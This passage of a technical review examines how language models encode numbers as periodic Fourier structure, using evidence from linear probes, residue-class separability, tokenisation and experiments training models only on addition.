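The two parts of the helix resemble the two kinds of pattern in these calculations. A smooth kernel gives slow waves, and the strongest wave runs from small numbers to large ones, like the helix's straight line. In GPT-J, the first principal component of the numbers 0 to 99 varies roughly linearly with the number. Distances between the vectors grow more slowly than the numerical differences, as they do along a curve. But the component jumps at 100, so one smooth kernel cannot describe two-digit and three-digit numbers together.

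The circle of period 100 probably belongs with the slow waves. Between 0 and 99 it completes one cycle, while the second component of a bent line with s = 1 completes 1.05, so a true period of 100 is hard to distinguish from the bend in the line over this range. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the fitted direction for the sine of period 100 was similar to that for the straight line, while most other directions were nearly at right angles. This similarity would be expected if the sine and the straight line together describe one slow curve.

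Their replacement test, described earlier, also indicates how much each part matters for addition. The real vector raised the model's score for the correct sum by 8.34, the helix by 7.21 and the circles without the straight line by 6.83. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by 3.09. The straight line seems to contribute little, but the circle of period 100 can partly substitute for it. The helix does not capture the whole representation, since a description using principal components did better on three of five other numerical tasks.

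Zhou and colleagues separated slow from fast waves more directly by removing one or the other from module outputs in their fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, counting periods above 10.4 as slow. Removing slow waves from the MLPs reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 35.9%, and the wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. Removing fast waves from the attention modules reduced accuracy to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. In this model, slow waves determine the approximate size of the answer and fast waves determine its last digit.

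Number frequencies can explain spikes at the fast periods but not circles. Each token has a single frequency, which can only move its vector back and forth along one direction, and a circle needs two. Period 2 is an exception because it only alternates. The sizes of the fitted circles also suggest another source. In GPT-J they roughly increase with the period, whereas in the round-number calculation, period 5 is at least as strong as period 10. Co-occurrence is the obvious candidate, and it also affects whether a linear probe can recover a number's remainder from its embedding.

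### Agreement between models

If the text determines these patterns, models trained on similar text should have similar number embeddings. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, report that models from different families develop equivalent wave-like structures. They compared the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, which all have a separate token for each number from 0 to 999.

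Similarities between pairs of numbers, calculated within each model, matched more closely across every pair of models than similarities among a random sample of 1,000 other tokens. Some models, especially in the Phi family, matched the others less well.

Štefánik and colleagues also ranked the Fourier frequencies by strength, and all eight models had the same top 63. This perfect agreement partly reflects the choice of cutoff, because they picked 63 as the largest number for which all the models agreed. But random tokens agreed much less at that cutoff. Preferences for multiples of 10 and 5 account for only five of these frequencies. The others could include slow waves and the many weak spikes that multiples of 100 produce.

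The paper calls number representations "broadly interchangeable", but its direct evidence is about layers rather than models. A probe trained to read numbers in one layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked in most other layers, apart from the first and last. The comparison between models shows only that their embeddings have the same arrangement, not that one model could use another's vectors.

This agreement also does not show what causes the shared representation. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that it could result from the models' design and training method. The spikes that Fu and colleagues found in GloVe and in plain counts are evidence that the text causes the main periods, but not necessarily that it causes the finer agreement.

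At least one model, OLMo 2 32B, is an exception. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found that its number embeddings bear little resemblance to the usual wave-like pattern, though it still adds and subtracts well, with error rates of 0.05% and 0.37%. The later comparison did not include this model because hardware limits ruled out those with more than 30 billion parameters. If OLMo 2 32B's training text has the usual number frequencies, then those frequencies do not guarantee the pattern in a model's input embeddings. The model may instead store the pattern in its output vectors, which Kadlčík and colleagues did not examine.

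## Fourier spikes and the separation of residue classes

Number frequencies correctly predict that a model's embeddings have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. These spikes do not guarantee that numbers with the same last digit have embeddings similar enough for a linear probe to read the digit from them. Fu and colleagues trained models with almost identical spikes, and such a probe identified the last digit of 87% of numbers in one model but did no better than guessing in another.

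### What a spike measures

A residue class is the set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by T, so for T = 10 there is one class for each last digit. Write μᵣ for the average embedding of class r and μ for the average of all N embeddings. Fu and colleagues compare two kinds of spread:

S_B = (1/T) · Σ (μᵣ − μ)(μᵣ − μ)ᵀ, summed over the T classes

S_W = (1/N) · Σ (e(n) − μᵣ)(e(n) − μᵣ)ᵀ, summed over all numbers n, where r is the class of n

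The between-class scatter S_B measures how far apart the class averages are. The within-class scatter S_W measures how far numbers lie from the average of their own class. Both are matrices with one row and one column per embedding dimension. The trace of each matrix, written Tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries and gives the corresponding mean squared distance.

The harmonics of period T are the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T, and Φ_T is the total power of the embeddings at these frequencies. If N is a multiple of T, then

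Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N

This holds because, at a harmonic, the exponential in the Fourier transform has the same value for every number in a class, so the result depends only on the class averages. All other frequencies except zero add to the within-class scatter. In the earlier example of ten numbers with embeddings +1 and −1, the class averages are +1 and −1, so Tr(S_B) is 1, which equals the power of 10 divided by N = 10. (A remark in the paper inverts the relation, but the proof and this example support the form given here.)

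The power at period 10 therefore depends on how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are, and not on how much the numbers within each class vary. Theorem 1 of the paper draws two conclusions:

- (i) Without any power at the harmonics (Φ_T = 0), the class averages all coincide, so a linear probe can do no better than guess the remainder.
- (ii) For any T of at least 2, Φ_T can be as large as we like while no linear classifier beats the chance rate 1/T by more than any small margin we choose.

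### High power without readable digits

To prove part (ii), Fu and colleagues construct embeddings with a single entry:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

The symbol ⌊n/T⌋ means n/T rounded down. For T = 10, the first term depends on the last digit and the second on the remaining digits. With A = 1 and B = 0.01, the embedding of 347 is 7 + 0.34 = 7.34. The embeddings of all numbers below 1000 that end in 7 lie between 7 and 7.99, so a linear classifier can divide the line into ten intervals and identify every last digit correctly.

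With B = 10, the embedding of 347 is 347. The numbers lie in their usual order, so their last digits cycle from 0 to 9. A linear classifier with ten classes can still cut the line into at most ten intervals, and it must give the same answer throughout each one. Every complete run of ten numbers contributes exactly one correct answer, and each of the nine cuts can add at most one more. The classifier is therefore right on at most 109 of the numbers 0 to 999, or 10.9%.

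Changing B has no effect on the class averages relative to one another, so the power stays the same:

| B (with A = 1) | Between-class scatter | Within-class scatter | Total power at the harmonics | Period 10 relative to neighbouring frequencies | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.25 | 0.083 | 8,250 | 1,000,000 times | 100% |
| 6.2 | 8.25 | 32,030 | 8,250 | 2.6 times | 10.9% |
| 10 | 8.25 | 83,325 | 8,250 | Equal | 10.9% |

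The table also shows a weakness in the theorem. A frequency can have high power without producing a spike, which has to stand out from its neighbours. At B = 10 there is no spike. The proof requires B to be greater than 9, where period 10 is at most about 1.2 times as strong as neighbouring frequencies. The middle row matches an example that Fu and colleagues plot, which still has a modest peak. Doubling every embedding also quadruples the power without making any number easier or harder to classify.

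A different example shows that a tall spike can coexist with poor classification. Each even number below 1,000 has the embedding 0.2 and each odd number has −0.2, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The power at period 2 is about 41 times the typical power at other periods, but the best threshold, zero, classifies only about 58% of the numbers correctly. The spike is tall because the Fourier transform adds up the weak pattern over all 1,000 numbers, whereas a probe has to classify each number from its own vector.

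Both examples have only one dimension, and the counterexample depends on this. The team's web summary describes the two terms of their construction as lying on independent axes, but if they did, a probe could ignore the axis for the remaining digits and read the last digit perfectly. In a real embedding, the result depends on whether the periodic pattern lies in directions where numbers of the same class also vary a lot.

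### The limits of part (i)

Part (i) is wrong as stated. Let the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the embeddings 0, −1, 0 and 1, and let T = 2. The even and odd numbers both have an average embedding of zero, so the power at period 2 is zero. But a linear classifier that labels a number odd when its embedding exceeds 0.5 misclassifies only the number 1, so its accuracy is 75%, against 50% for guessing. The classifier does better than guessing because the two classes differ in spread, even though their averages are equal.

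*LEACE* (2023), a paper about removing a concept from embeddings, proves the weaker statement that if all classes have the same average, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant one. This holds for any convex loss, including the logistic regression loss, which is the standard choice for training linear probes. The proof replaces each point with the average of its class, which cannot increase a linear predictor's expected loss. If the averages are equal, all the points become identical, so the predictor gives the same output for each of them.

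In the example with four numbers, the constant answer "50% odd" has an average logistic loss of 0.69. The score 2x − 1 for an embedding x puts the threshold at 0.5, but its loss is 1.00 because it is confidently wrong about the number 1. Logistic regression therefore favors the constant answer, even though the threshold rule is more accurate. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) explains that a logistic probe fitted to completion on such data gives every point the same score, even though other linear scores can be informative.

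Part (i) therefore holds for classifiers that compare class averages and for fully fitted logistic regression, but not for every linear classifier.

### Which parts of the text separate the classes

Since frequencies are enough to produce the spikes, Fu and colleagues looked for what else the residue classes need. They trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, changing one property of the data at a time. They then trained a linear probe to predict n mod T from the embeddings of single-token numbers, and scored it with Cohen's κ:

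κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

On this scale, here multiplied by 100, guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100. Each embedding has 1,024 entries and there are at most 1,000 numbers, so only the probe's score on numbers it was not trained on is informative.

The team changed the data in four ways:

- They limited the context to windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens.
- They divided the text into segments with at most one, two or eight number tokens and prevented the model from looking across segment boundaries. The text itself stayed the same.
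- They replaced the numbers in each training sequence with a run of consecutive numbers from other documents. The numbers still followed one another in a natural order, but a price might now stand where a year had been.
- They redrew every number at random from the overall number frequencies, as described earlier.

| Training condition | κ at mod 10 | Last digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 | 87% |
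| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 | 79% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 | 75% |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 | 58% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 | 57% |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.3 | 53% |
| One number per segment | 45.0 | 51% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.3 | 46% |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 | 36% |
| Numbers redrawn at random | About 0 | About 10% |

The spikes were nearly the same in every case. With one number per segment, the model can learn only from the words around each number, and it still scores 45.0. After the swap, it can learn which numbers tend to follow one another but not which words go with them, and it scores 28.8. Both kinds of co-occurrence therefore contain information about the last digit. Their relative importance is harder to judge because splitting the text into segments also shortens the context, which lowers the score even when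 numbers can interact.

A context of two tokens is the closest of these conditions to a table of pair counts, since the model can learn only how often each token follows another. It gets almost half of the last digits right. Counts of adjacent pairs therefore give much better results than frequencies alone, although the original model's κ was 45 points higher still.

The failure with random numbers resembles the construction in the theorem. Frequency places the numbers along a single line, and both roundness and size affect their positions. Under the rule Dorogovtsev and colleagues found for web pages, ordinary numbers near 100 are about 17 times as common as those near 900. An ordinary number near 100 can therefore be as common as a multiple of 10 near 900, so a probe cannot identify round numbers by frequency alone. Frequency also gives no reason to expect numbers ending in 3 to differ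 from those ending in 7.

### Counts, architectures and optimisers

Fu and colleagues also tested older word-embedding methods on the same 10 billion tokens. Vectors from positive PMI scored 27.1 at mod 10, and word2vec scored 29.3. These are the most direct measurements of how well pair counts predict the separation of last digits. The scores correspond to a probe accuracy of about 35%, far above chance but well below the transformer's 87%.

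A better way to calculate vectors from counts might narrow the gap. On word analogies, vectors from M* did about eight times as well as vectors from PMI, but Fu and colleagues did not test M* on numbers. The transformer trained with one number per segment also outperformed both older methods, so some of the transformer's advantage does not depend on numbers appearing together in a segment.

The network's design matters even when the text stays the same. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent networks, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. The team trained both of them and the transformer with two optimisers, the rules that turn prediction errors into changes in a network's weights:

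| Architecture | κ at mod 10 with Muon | κ at mod 10 with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

No formula that uses only corpus counts can predict both numbers in the same row, because the corpus is the same for both. It could at most predict an approximate level, or the order in which different moduli become readable.

The LSTM, an older recurrent network, stayed near chance at every modulus, with either 4 or 12 layers. Yet it had more power at period 10 than the transformer, and its spectrum closely resembled that of the number frequencies. To explain the difference, Fu and colleagues calculated the Fisher discriminant, the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction. It was about a hundred times smaller for the LSTM than for the transformer.

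They prove that the power limits this ratio only loosely:

Φ_T / [N · (T − 1) · λ_max(S_W)] ≤ Fisher discriminant ≤ Φ_T / [N · λ_min(S_W)]

Here λ_max(S_W) and λ_min(S_W) are the largest and smallest within-class variances along any direction. Their ratio, the condition number of S_W, was 8,569 for the LSTM. At T = 10, the upper limit is therefore about 77,000 (9 × 8,569) times the lower limit. The spectrum cannot narrow this range because it sums the power over all dimensions, which discards the power's direction.

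Adding residual connections, which keep a running total across layers like a transformer's residual stream, partly fixed the LSTM's failure. The condition number fell to 1,048, and κ rose to 85 at mod 2 and 39 at mod 10. The text evidently contained usable information about last digits, but the original LSTM did not learn to represent it in a form that a linear probe could read.

### Eight pretrained models

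The same probe gave the following values of κ for models that other organisations had trained. It used between 819 and 1,000 numbers, depending on how many have their own token:

| Modulus | GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Mamba-2.8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
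| 3 | −3.5 | −10.4 | 34.3 | 73.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 48.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 77.6 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 82.0 | 96.8 | 84.0 | 98.4 |
| 5 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 4.0 | 35.2 | 60.6 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 98.1 |
| 7 | −9.4 | −12.8 | −7.1 | −10.1 | −10.2 | 5.7 | −8.1 | 84.4 |
| 8 | 36.9 | 32.0 | 29.9 | 53.6 | 54.5 | 49.5 | 41.4 | 95.4 |
| 9 | −6.9 | −8.7 | −2.9 | −1.1 | 10.5 | 30.6 | 3.3 | 92.0 |
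| 10 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Scores for mod 2, 5 and 10 are nearly perfect in all eight models. Fu and colleagues describe scores for moduli that share no factor with 10 as mostly at chance. That is true of mod 7 and mod 9 but not of mod 3, where only the two GPT-2 models are at chance and three of the others score above 98.

Some intermediate scores are less impressive than they look, because the remainder for one modulus can partly determine the remainder for another. A probe that detects only whether n is odd or even can classify n mod 4 correctly half of the time, which gives a κ of 33. The 300-million-parameter transformer scored 34.9 at mod 4, so it may have learned nothing about that modulus beyond odd and even. Similarly, n mod 3 alone is enough for a κ of 25 at mod 9, which accounts for most of Mamba-2.8B's 30.6.

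The negative scores reflect more than chance. GPT-2 XL's −12.8 at mod 7 means an accuracy of about 3%, compared with 14% for guessing. A likely reason is that a number's embedding resembles those of numbers that differ from it by 1, 10 or 100. None of these has the same remainder at mod 3, 7 or 9, so a probe that has learned the right answers for similar numbers will tend to give a wrong one for the number left out. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a related error in several recent models. In early layers, probes mistook the last digit of a count they had not been trained on for a neighbouring digit 27% to 79% of the time.

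### What a score near chance leaves open

A linear probe can fail on a remainder even when the embedding identifies the number exactly. Kadlčík and colleagues used a probe designed for wave-like patterns. It reduces an embedding to 100 values and chooses the number from 0 to 999 whose fixed code of sines and cosines matches them best. They tested it on numbers it had not been trained on. For the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the probe correctly identified all but four of the 1,000 numbers. A number determines its remainder mod 7, yet the linear probe scored −7.1 on that remainder.

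This happens because a linear classifier assigns each class a single convex region. The numbers 0, 7, 14 and so on can each have a distinct position without sharing a convex region that excludes the other classes. The same effect occurs at mod 5 in the 300-million-parameter transformer. The last digit determines the remainder, so merging the answers of the mod-10 probe would classify at least 87% of numbers correctly. But a probe trained directly on mod 5 had a κ of 63.5, or 71% correct, presumably because numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 8 do not share such a region.

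Even when a probe scores highly, the model might not use the information the probe reads. The same 2026 study of task modelling rotated the period-10 component of a representation to change the digit it encoded. The rotation changed the model's answer in at most 6 of 180 prompts, and never to the answer it implied.

### Counts and the other moduli

The preference for round numbers predicts part of the pattern in the table. Extra occurrences of multiples of 10 add power at periods 10, 5 and 2, and multiples of 100 add a little at period 4 but none at period 8. The scores follow the same order, with classes mod 4 easier to separate than classes mod 8 in every model, and harder than classes mod 2, 5 and 10. Frequencies alone cannot separate the classes, but they may reflect the same habit of counting in tens that shapes the co-occurrences.

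A preference for round numbers gives no reason to expect structure mod 3, 7 or 9. Fu and colleagues report frequency spikes only at periods 2, 5 and 10, although people also count in dozens and weeks, and a preference for multiples of 12 would add power at period 3.

Representing the digits separately would not help either. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that models represent numbers digit by digit, based on circular probes for individual digits in several bases. If an embedding were the sum of one vector for each digit, the averages of the three residue classes mod 3 would nearly coincide, leaving almost no power at period 3. This is because divisibility by 3 depends on the sum of the digits, and every digit occurs almost equally often in all three classes. A model that scores 99.8 at mod 3 must represent some combination of digits,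 or the number as a whole.

A co-occurrence kernel that simply fades with numerical distance gives longer periods more strength, so mod 7 should become readable before mod 3, but the models show the opposite order. Predicting the observed order would require M* to have bumps at differences that are multiples of 3 and weaker ones at multiples of 7. Fu and colleagues do not report M* at these differences, so no known count statistic predicts the scores at mod 3, 7 and 9.

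If such bumps exist but are weak, the theory of limited dimensions would explain why larger models do better. The three Llama models fit this explanation, since their mod 3 scores rise with size, from 34.3 to 73.7 to 99.8. Mamba-2.8B does not, because it scores far higher than the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B. DeepSeek-V3 is the largest model and one of the newest, so its success at mod 7 could come from its size, its training text or its training method.

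It is also unclear how these remainders would help models. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B for every period from 1 to 150 as the model added two numbers below 200. From about layer 15, where the model combines the two numbers, they found clear signals at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 and more diffuse ones at longer periods. They do not list period 3, although the embeddings of the closely related Llama-3-8B separate the three residue classes modulo 3 almost perfectly.

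## How tokenisation changes the result

The tests on residue classes used the embeddings of numbers that are single tokens. The tokeniser determines which numbers these are and affects the counts used to make a prediction. In networks trained only to add, changing the tokeniser can make periods 2, 5 and 10 appear or disappear.

### Three ways to cut a number

Older tokenisers cut numbers into irregular pieces. They use byte pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, report that GPT-3's vocabulary may include 710 but not 711, although it has nearly every three-digit multiple of 10. Many later tokenisers follow a fixed rule instead:

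| Rule | Models | Tokens for 1735 | Numbers from 0 to 999 with their own token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit at a time | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen 2 | 1, 7, 3, 5 | 10 |
| Up to three digits, from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 | 173, 5 | 1,000 |
| BPE | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J | Varies | 819 in GPT-2 |

A single-digit tokeniser has only ten number embeddings, too few to compute a spectrum along the number line. Researchers have to use a representation from a later layer, usually at the last digit, after attention has brought in the earlier digits.

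BPE doesn't give every number its own token, which leaves gaps in the list. Filling the gaps with zeros would create false peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, because multiples of 10 are rarely missing. Closing the gaps would shift the later numbers, so entries ten places apart would no longer share a last digit. An unbroken run, such as the numbers 0 to 520 that Zhou and colleagues used, avoids both problems. BPE also makes it hard to separate the tokeniser's effect from the text's, because a number's frequency in the tokeniser's own training text affects whether it gets a token.

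### Counting numbers or counting tokens

The token "125" also appears in longer numbers, so its frequency differs from that of the number 125. Under the three-digit rule, "12500" becomes 125 and 00, while "12,500" becomes 12, a comma and 500. This amount therefore adds to the count of a round token, 500, only if the writer used a comma. Years from 1700 to 2029 add to the counts of the tokens 170 to 202, whether or not those tokens are round.

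A forecast of Fourier spikes should therefore use counts made with the model's own tokeniser, as Fu and colleagues did. With a single-digit tokeniser, these counts show the frequency of each digit but not of multi-digit numbers.

Karkada and colleagues counted whole words rather than tokens, so their counts do not depend on the model's tokeniser. For example, "1776" is one item in their table but four tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Their prediction for years therefore cannot include effects of splitting a year into tokens, and any such effects in Gemma appear as deviations from the prediction.

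### Training on addition alone

To study number representations without any influence from ordinary text, Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from random weights on problems of the form a + b = c. Only errors in the answer counted towards the training objective. The results depended on whether numbers spanned several tokens:

| Numbers in the problems | Tokens per number | Moduli with nearly perfect probe scores |
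|---|---|---|
| Up to nine digits | One to three | 2, 5, 10 |
| Up to three digits | One | None |
| Six digits, three-digit tokeniser | Two | 2, 5, 10 |
| Six digits, six-digit tokeniser | Mostly one | None |

Models trained on nine-digit addition with either the Muon or AdamW optimiser developed sharp spikes at the expected periods and learned to add almost perfectly. The team sampled the numbers without favouring round ones, so a preference for multiples of 10 cannot explain the spikes. The corpus-based forecast would still match these models, so a match on periods 2, 5 and 10 is weak evidence about where a model's spikes came from.

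Three-digit addition covered every pair of numbers with a sum of at most 999. This gave about 500,000 problems, and the models saw each one roughly 1,000 times. The outcome varied with the optimiser and the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Models trained with Muon had spikes at periods unrelated to 2, 5 and 10. With AdamW and one seed, the model memorised the training problems and then, after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, suddenly began to solve new ones, a delayed improvement known as grokking. With the other seed, the model never fitted all the training problems and answered new ones at random. The team ran only two seeds per optimiser, too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

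The two tasks also differ in the length of the numbers and in how often problems repeat. The six-digit comparison removes the difference in length, but a six-digit tokeniser needs up to a million number tokens instead of about a thousand, so each embedding occurs roughly 2,000 times less often per problem. AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, found that small networks learn modular arithmetic more slowly when some tokens rarely appear in training, because those tokens' embeddings get few useful updates. The six-digit tokeniser may therefore have failed partly because each token had too few examples.

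### Sums modulo 1000

Fu and colleagues explain the difference by what each output token requires. Take 345,678 + 254,987 = 600,665. In groups of three digits, the last group is 678 + 987 = 1,665, of which the model writes 665 and carries 1. The group before it is 345 + 254 + 1 = 600. In general, each output token is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

where a and b are the matching groups in the two numbers. When every sum fits in one token, nothing ever wraps round at 1000, and the training problems would be the same if the modulus were 1111.

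Waves suit addition that wraps round at 1,000, because a wave that completes a whole number of cycles in 1,000 steps has the same value at 665 and 1,665. The network can therefore add positions on a circle without checking whether the total has passed 1,000. The networks also use the same vectors for input and output, so the output task directly shapes the embeddings.

This explains why the embeddings should contain waves, but not why the periods are 2, 5 and 10. A wave with 37 cycles per 1,000 steps would also return to its starting point after 1,000 steps. Fu and colleagues argue that the task raises the total power at the harmonics of period 1000, and therefore the power at every period that divides 1000. But for a list of 1,000 numbers, those harmonics include every frequency except zero. High total power then means only that the embeddings differ from one another, and all of it could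 lie at periods that don't divide 1000.

Misaligned groups might supply the missing reason. The formula assumes that the groups line up from the right, but Llama 3's tokeniser cuts from the left. It would turn 1234567 + 345678 = 1580245 into

123|456|7 + 345|678 = 158|024|5

To produce the final 5, the network has to add 7 and 678 and keep only the last digit, so it needs 678 modulo 10. If the training problems were split into tokens this way, adding numbers of different lengths would constantly require last digits, which periods 10, 5 and 2 encode. Training on numbers of equal length would test this.

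Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, provide separate evidence that output tokenisation matters most. They trained small transformers on three-digit addition and independently varied the tokenisation of the question and the answer. Models that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly with all ten seeds, while models that wrote it as one token learned unreliably, however the question was split.

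Input tokenisation also had some effect. Among the best models with single-token answers, accuracy was 98.9% when the question was split into digits and 85.3% when it was not. The experiment used numbers written with the units first and probed for the digits of the answer rather than for Fourier spikes, so it supports the emphasis on output tokens but does not test the formula modulo 1000.

### Bases 10, 15 and 16

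If addition produces the periods, they should change with the number base. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three bases. Linear probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly in base 10, and recovered remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the probes did no better than chance and the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies.

The proposed explanation is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which the remainders modulo two numbers without a common factor determine the remainder modulo their product. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves 2 when divided by 5. A network can therefore add modulo 10 by adding modulo 2 and modulo 5 separately. Sixteen is not the product of two smaller numbers without a common factor. Its smaller divisors are 2, 4 and 8, and the remainder modulo 8 determines the remainders modulo 2 and 4 but leaves two possibilities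 modulo 16. On this view, learning the smaller remainders would help the base-16 network little.

The theorem identifies which bases divide into independent problems, but it does not show that such a division is necessary for a network to learn periodic features. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained networks on addition modulo many numbers, including primes and powers of two. The networks learned waves in every case, and the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus.

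McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to use the Chinese Remainder Theorem. With modulus 66, they found a preference for frequencies that divide 66 exactly. But networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that do not divide 66, and the neurons for both kinds behaved alike. McCracken and colleagues concluded that networks use an approximate version of the theorem that does not require exact factors.

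This version allows arbitrary spikes in base 16, since a network could add with waves that do not make remainders modulo 2 or 16 easy to read. But it would allow the same in base 10, so it does not explain why only bases 10 and 15 favoured exact divisors. The explanation from misaligned groups is also hard to reconcile with the base 16 result, because misaligned numbers in base 16 would require remainders modulo 16.

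It is also unclear whether the base-16 model learned to add. Fu and colleagues say it learned no better than random guessing, which could refer to the probes or to the sums. Further runs in bases 8, 12 and 13 would test the theorem more directly. The theorem predicts readable remainders modulo 3, 4 and 12 in base 12, and none in bases 8 or 13.

### Digits inside multi-digit tokens

Pre-trained models represent individual digits even when their tokens do not separate them. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Amit Levy and Mor Geva compared Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit, with Llama 3 8B, whose tokens can contain several digits. They trained a circular probe for each digit on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested the probes on the remaining 200. The probes recovered every digit of a number 92% of the time in Mistral and 91% in Llama, averaged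 over the layers from layer 3 onwards. In most other bases, accuracy was at most about 20%.

A single circle with 2,000 positions identified fewer than 1% of the numbers. Neighbouring positions are only 0.18 degrees apart, so a small error gives the wrong number, and the models could still represent the whole number despite this result. The digit circles are also related to the Fourier periods. The circle for the last digit is a wave of period 10, and the circles for the tens and hundreds digits are stepped versions of waves with periods 100 and 1,000.

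To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit halfway round its circle. Moving the 7, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement, and came close about half the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but they are probably not the model's only representation of the number.

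Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, obtained larger effects by editing groups of neurons instead. In Llama 3 8B, they replaced the activity of neurons sensitive to the units digit with activity from a second addition problem. In 51% of cases, the units digit of the answer changed to that of the second problem's answer and the remaining digits stayed the same. The rate was 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. They found similar groups of neurons in Gemma 2 9B, which reads one digit at a time.

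Digit structure appears with both kinds of tokeniser, so single-digit tokens cannot be its only cause. Number words are a further check, because the tokeniser splits "twenty-two" quite differently from "22". Probes trained only on numerals identified 68.6% of the words from "zero" to "fifty" at the best layer of Llama 3 8B.

### Years that end alike and states with two-token names

Karkada and colleagues took Gemma 2 2B's representation of each year from the last token, which is "5" for 1735, 1835 and 1935. The three representations start from the same embedding and differ only in what attention adds from the earlier digits, so they remain unusually similar. This explains the bright stripes in the Gram matrix mentioned earlier. A Fourier analysis of these vectors would show a spike at period 10 even if the corpus statistics had no 10-year pattern.

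Using Llama 3 would not solve the problem, because its tokeniser splits these years into 173, 183 or 193 followed by 5. A simple correction is to average the vectors of all years with the same last digit and subtract that average from each vector. This would remove any pattern that depends only on the last digit and leave the slow curve from 1700 to 2020 almost intact.

The state names cause a different problem. Karkada and colleagues left the component for two-token names out of the maps, which was reasonable because it reflects tokenisation and not geography. But they decided this after seeing the component, and a reader cannot tell how much two-token names also affect the remaining components. Repeating the analysis with only single-token names would settle this without removing any component by hand.

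The last token can also make a probe's result look more impressive than it is. In another test, Fu and colleagues probed the last token of numbers up to 999,999 for remainders. Llama-3-8B scored 99.1 at mod 10 and 92.1 at mod 1000, on the scale where guessing scores 0. If they sampled the numbers evenly, nine in ten had six digits. Llama's last token for a six-digit number contains the final three digits, which determine both remainders. The remainder mod 7 also depends on the earlier digits, and Llama scored −0.5 on it.

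### Separating the tokeniser from the text

According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi use an extra token at 10 and another at 100, whereas Llama 3 uses one token each for 9, 10, 99 and 100. Levy and Geva nevertheless found that the numbers below 100 form a half-circle of their own in layer 2 of Llama 3 8B. An extra token cannot explain this break. The tokeniser could still contribute through the counts, because three-digit tokens also occur at the start of longer numbers, while one- and two-digit tokens do not.

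Separators change how a trained model's tokeniser splits a number without changing its value. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 addition problems with seven to nine digits. Adding commas, which grouped the digits from the right, raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%. The model's familiarity with commas in real text probably doesn't explain the gain, because spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well, and separators that preserved the original splits did not help. The same method could test whether tokenisation affects a representation. If a number's position on a ring changes with the separator, the tokeniser is at least partly responsible.

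GloVe works with whole words rather than breaking numbers into three-digit pieces, and it has the same spikes, so the spikes can appear without splitting. FastText is a weaker control because it can build a word's vector from shorter strings of characters, which gives numbers with shared digits similar vectors from the start.

The most direct control would be to train the same network on the same ordinary text with single-digit, three-digit and whole-number tokenisers. The counts of whole numbers would be identical, so systematic differences between the models would come from tokenisation. Researchers could compare the representations at a word after the number, where all three models would read the same token. Fu and colleagues varied the tokeniser for addition but used Llama 3's tokeniser for their language experiments.

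## What counts as confirmation

A match between a predicted shape and an observed one is good evidence only if the two could easily have differed. That depends on how independent the observed vectors are of the counts used to make the prediction, and on how many other explanations lead to the same shape.

### Five grades of evidence

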